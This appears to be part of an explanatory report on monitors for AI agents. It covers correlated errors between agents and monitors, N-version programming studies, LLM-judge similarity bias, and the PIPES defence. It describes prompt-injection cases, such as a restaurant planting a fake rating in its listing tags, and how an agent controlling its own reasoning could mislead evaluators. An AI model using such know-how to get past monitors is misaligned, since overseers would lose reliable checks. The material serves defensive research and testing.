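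A monitor can avoid the image encoder by using a separate source. The page's text may contain the price as characters, and the payment service has the amount it is about to charge. But such sources can miss things that a screenshot shows. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes notification banners on a Linux desktop that appear on the screen but not in the system's list of open windows. A monitor that relied on the list would miss a deceptive banner, while a simple comparison of two screenshots would detect it.

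It also matters who controls the source. A seller who alters a product picture may also control the page's text, so one attacker can control two sources that the agent treats as separate. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, checked a computer-use agent against the page structure and against a second company's vision model. They found that neither check was sufficient and that broader checks caused more false alarms. The payment service's record is a better source for the price because neither the seller's page nor the agent can rewrite it.

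### The condition for an added monitor to help

A group of monitors can distinguish two inputs if at least one of its members can. Mahran therefore proves that adding a monitor improves the group's ability to distinguish inputs only if the new monitor can distinguish a pair that no existing monitor can.

In the earlier example of twenty maths solutions, a judge who checks only the final answer sorts them into ten classes. A second judge who checks only whether the reasoning is valid sorts them into two, but together the judges can tell all twenty apart. If the second judge instead checks whether the final answer is even, the pair still has only ten classes, because the first judge already separates even answers from odd ones. A crude monitor that uses a new kind of information can therefore add more than a sophisticated one that uses the same kind as the existing monitor.

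The result concerns what the monitors can distinguish, but their alarms may not use all of that information. Suppose one monitor receives the page's text, which gives a price of $1,500, and another receives the agent's note that the item costs $150. Neither figure is suspicious by itself, so the monitors catch the error only if some program compares the two.

Mahran also analyses an agent that controls one of the sources, such as its own written reasoning, and uses it to mislead. If the evaluator checks all the sources against one another, and the agent can't interfere with the others, the agent can hide only differences that don't show up in any other source. A log that the agent can't edit adds another independent source, but a longer explanation doesn't, because the agent writes that too.

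### How shared misses change the arithmetic

Suppose the agent misses 30% of attacked inputs, and so does the monitor. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(agent misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the agent misses).

If an agent misses 300 of 1,000 attacked inputs and its monitor's failures are independent of the agent's, a monitor that also misses 30% of inputs will catch 210 of those 300, so both miss 9% of all the inputs. If the monitor instead misses 90% of what the agent misses, it catches only 30 of the 300, and both miss 27%.

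Testing the monitor alone wouldn't reveal this difference. In the second case, the monitor misses 270 of the 300 items the agent misses and could miss 30 of the other 700, which again makes 30% overall. It would then score the same alone as the independent monitor, although it catches only a seventh as many of the agent's misses.

Adding monitors also adds false alarms. If two monitors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless inputs, and either can stop the agent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% when their false alarms are independent. In a 20-step task, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 64% with one monitor to 87% with two, if the steps are also independent.

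If two monitors err independently, each raising false alarms on 5% of inputs and missing 30% of attacks, requiring both to agree before stopping the agent would cut false alarms to 0.25% of inputs. But it would let 51% of attacks through, because at least one monitor would miss them. If the monitors always made the same mistakes, the rates would stay at 5% and 30%, because the second monitor would add nothing.

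### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The expected benefit of this method depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases.

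Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the average suggests. One program failed in 97 of the million cases, and a program from the other university failed in 94 of those 97. If the second program had been used as a check, it would have missed 97% of the first program's errors, even though its overall failure rate of only 0.23% suggested it would catch nearly all of them.

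The programmers made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Although the programs were developed separately, their faults still had a common cause, because all the programmers had to solve the same difficult problem. Similarly, two encoders that share no weights or training data may both fail to read a faint digit on a receipt correctly.

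Knight and Leveson are careful not to overgeneralise their result. They tested one problem with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and they don't conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment does show that independence can fail badly even when the developers never communicate, so the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes it.

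Testing cannot show that an agent and its monitor fail independently when the claimed failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. To show with 95% confidence that an agent and its monitor fail together less than once in a million inputs, a developer would need about three million representative tests with no joint failures.

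### Errors that language models share

Similar measurements now exist for language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, which has the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42, where zero means no more agreement than chance and one means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

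Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without giving the judges the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Models that resemble a capable judge also tend to be more accurate, which would raise their scores anyway, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

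A judge that shares a misconception with the model it grades will approve the resulting error. This is the text version of a common-cause miss. Shared misconceptions probably explain part of the bias, but the study is correlational and can't rule out other causes, such as judges preferring a familiar style.

Developers also can't count on models' mistakes becoming more independent as the models improve. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), even after they accounted for shared developers and architectures. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33%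 by chance.

Unlike the earlier 90%, that 60% is the chance that two wrong answers match. It matters for a monitor that answers the question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the agent's. If the monitor and agent are both wrong on the same 20% of inputs and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, those errors go undetected on 12% of inputs. The monitor raises an alarm on the other 8%, even though its own answer is also wrong.

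Company names are an unreliable guide to which models are similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the models have no publicly stated connection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Developers therefore have to measure how often the particular pair they intend to use makes the same mistakes.

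High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. In a small sample of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared.

A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer when too few models give it. Stopping the agent whenever any model disagrees would make more use of those correct answers, but it would also cause many more false alarms.

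All these tests used text questions, many of them about specialist knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence about perception. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) evaluated 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation between two models' scores on individual questions was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

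Changing to a different family therefore reduced the correlation only modestly. In the earlier example, where agent and monitor each miss 30%, a correlation of r means that both miss

0.09 + 0.21r

of the inputs. With Bugaud's averages, that would be about 23% within a family and 20% between families, much closer to the 27% case than to the 9% case.

These figures are only a rough guide to a monitor's performance. Bugaud used ordinary questions, and some were ambiguous enough to lower every model's score, which inflates the correlation. Attacked images could produce more overlap or less, depending on which models the attacker used to compute them. The strongest of the attacks on commercial models would have fooled models from two companies on more than half of the images, if both had received the same images.

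### Checking who supplied the information

Besides using a different model, one way to make a check more independent is to give it information that the agent normally lacks. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) does this for the text that tools return to an agent.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and another 3.9. The lower-rated restaurant controls the tags on its listing and uses them to state that its rating is now 4.9. The agent orders from it, and a monitor that checks the order against the user's request approves, because the order would be correct if the 4.9 rating were real. The tokenizer and the language model register every word of the tags correctly, but the agent gives those words too much authority.

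PIPES screens the returned text before it reaches the agent, using two rules. Each piece of text should contain the kind of information expected there, and a less trusted source may not override a more trusted one. The restaurant's tags break both rules, since tags should describe the food and only the platform sets ratings. For tools with fixed fields, the developer specifies in advance who controls each field and what it may contain. For emails and web pages, PIPES infers what the text should contain from what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the text should contain a code and come from GitHub's authenticated address. In the experiments, PIPES removed any piece of text that broke a rule.

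The attacker could revise the planted text up to ten times per case and saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence after each failure. The table shows averages over six groups of tasks and includes three other defences for comparison. The action check reviews what the agent proposes to do, PromptArmor looks for planted instructions in the returned text, and DRIFT does both.

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna | Score on ordinary tasks, Gemma 4 |
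|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% |
| Action check | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

When Gemma 4 was the agent, PIPES also used Gemma 4 as its screener. A monitor that shares every component with the agent can therefore still catch most of these attacks if it receives different information and answers a narrower question. PromptArmor used the same model at the same point in the system but lacked the information about sources, and it let through about 15 times as many attacks. The two defences differ in other ways too, so the missing information may not explain the whole gap.

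Kariyappa and colleagues point out that PIPES checks authority rather than truth, so a wrong rating from the platform itself passes. The method also needs trustworthy labels for who wrote what. The attacks changed only one piece of text at a time. The attacker was also Gemma 4, so a stronger model or a patient person might succeed more often. Some groups contained only 20 attacks, and no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

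PIPES would probably not help with the altered product photographs described earlier. Sellers are allowed to supply product pictures, so an altered picture still comes from the expected source and appears in the expected place. PIPES would also not help the shopping agent with the misread price, because the seller's page was correct.

### What to record and test before claiming independence

A developer who claims that a monitor is independent should first record everything the monitor and the agent have in common. That includes the encoders theirs derive from, the training data and the models used to filter it, the rules for shrinking images, the text extractor and the tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer tend to react similarly to misspelt text. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the link between models with a common origin. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports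 that errors in a foundation model carry over to models fine-tuned from it. The record should also say who can alter each source of information, and whether the monitor receives anything the agent wrote.

Such a record can reveal a shared cause, but Knight and Leveson's programs show why it can't rule one out. The developer also has to run the agent and the monitor on the same inputs and count how often the monitor misses what the agent misses. If that rate is well above the monitor's overall miss rate, their misses are not independent. Separate counts for small print, misleading labels, altered images and hidden text are more useful than one average, because the monitor's misses may be independent of the agent's for one kind of input but not for another.

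A developer can test Mahran's condition directly with pairs of inputs that differ in one important fact, such as two pages that are identical except that one lists a price of $150 and the other $1,500. If the agent responds identically to both pages but the monitor's output changes, the monitor has picked up a difference that the agent's response did not reflect. The developer should then check that this change triggers an alarm.

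Testers should use attacks that target the whole system, including the monitor. If an image is computed to fool only the agent, the monitor will look more independent than it would be against an attacker who knows about both. Testers should also count false alarms over complete tasks, because alarms that seem rare per click can interrupt most 20-click tasks.

The number of tests matters because only the agent's misses provide evidence about the conditional rate. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines the uncertainty in comparisons of two models' errors. If an agent misses 30 of 100 attacked inputs and the monitor misses nine of those 30, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The agent might miss only 1% of ordinary inputs, in which case collecting 30 misses would take about 3,000 tests. The developer has to repeat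 the measurement whenever either model changes, because an update can introduce a new shared weakness.
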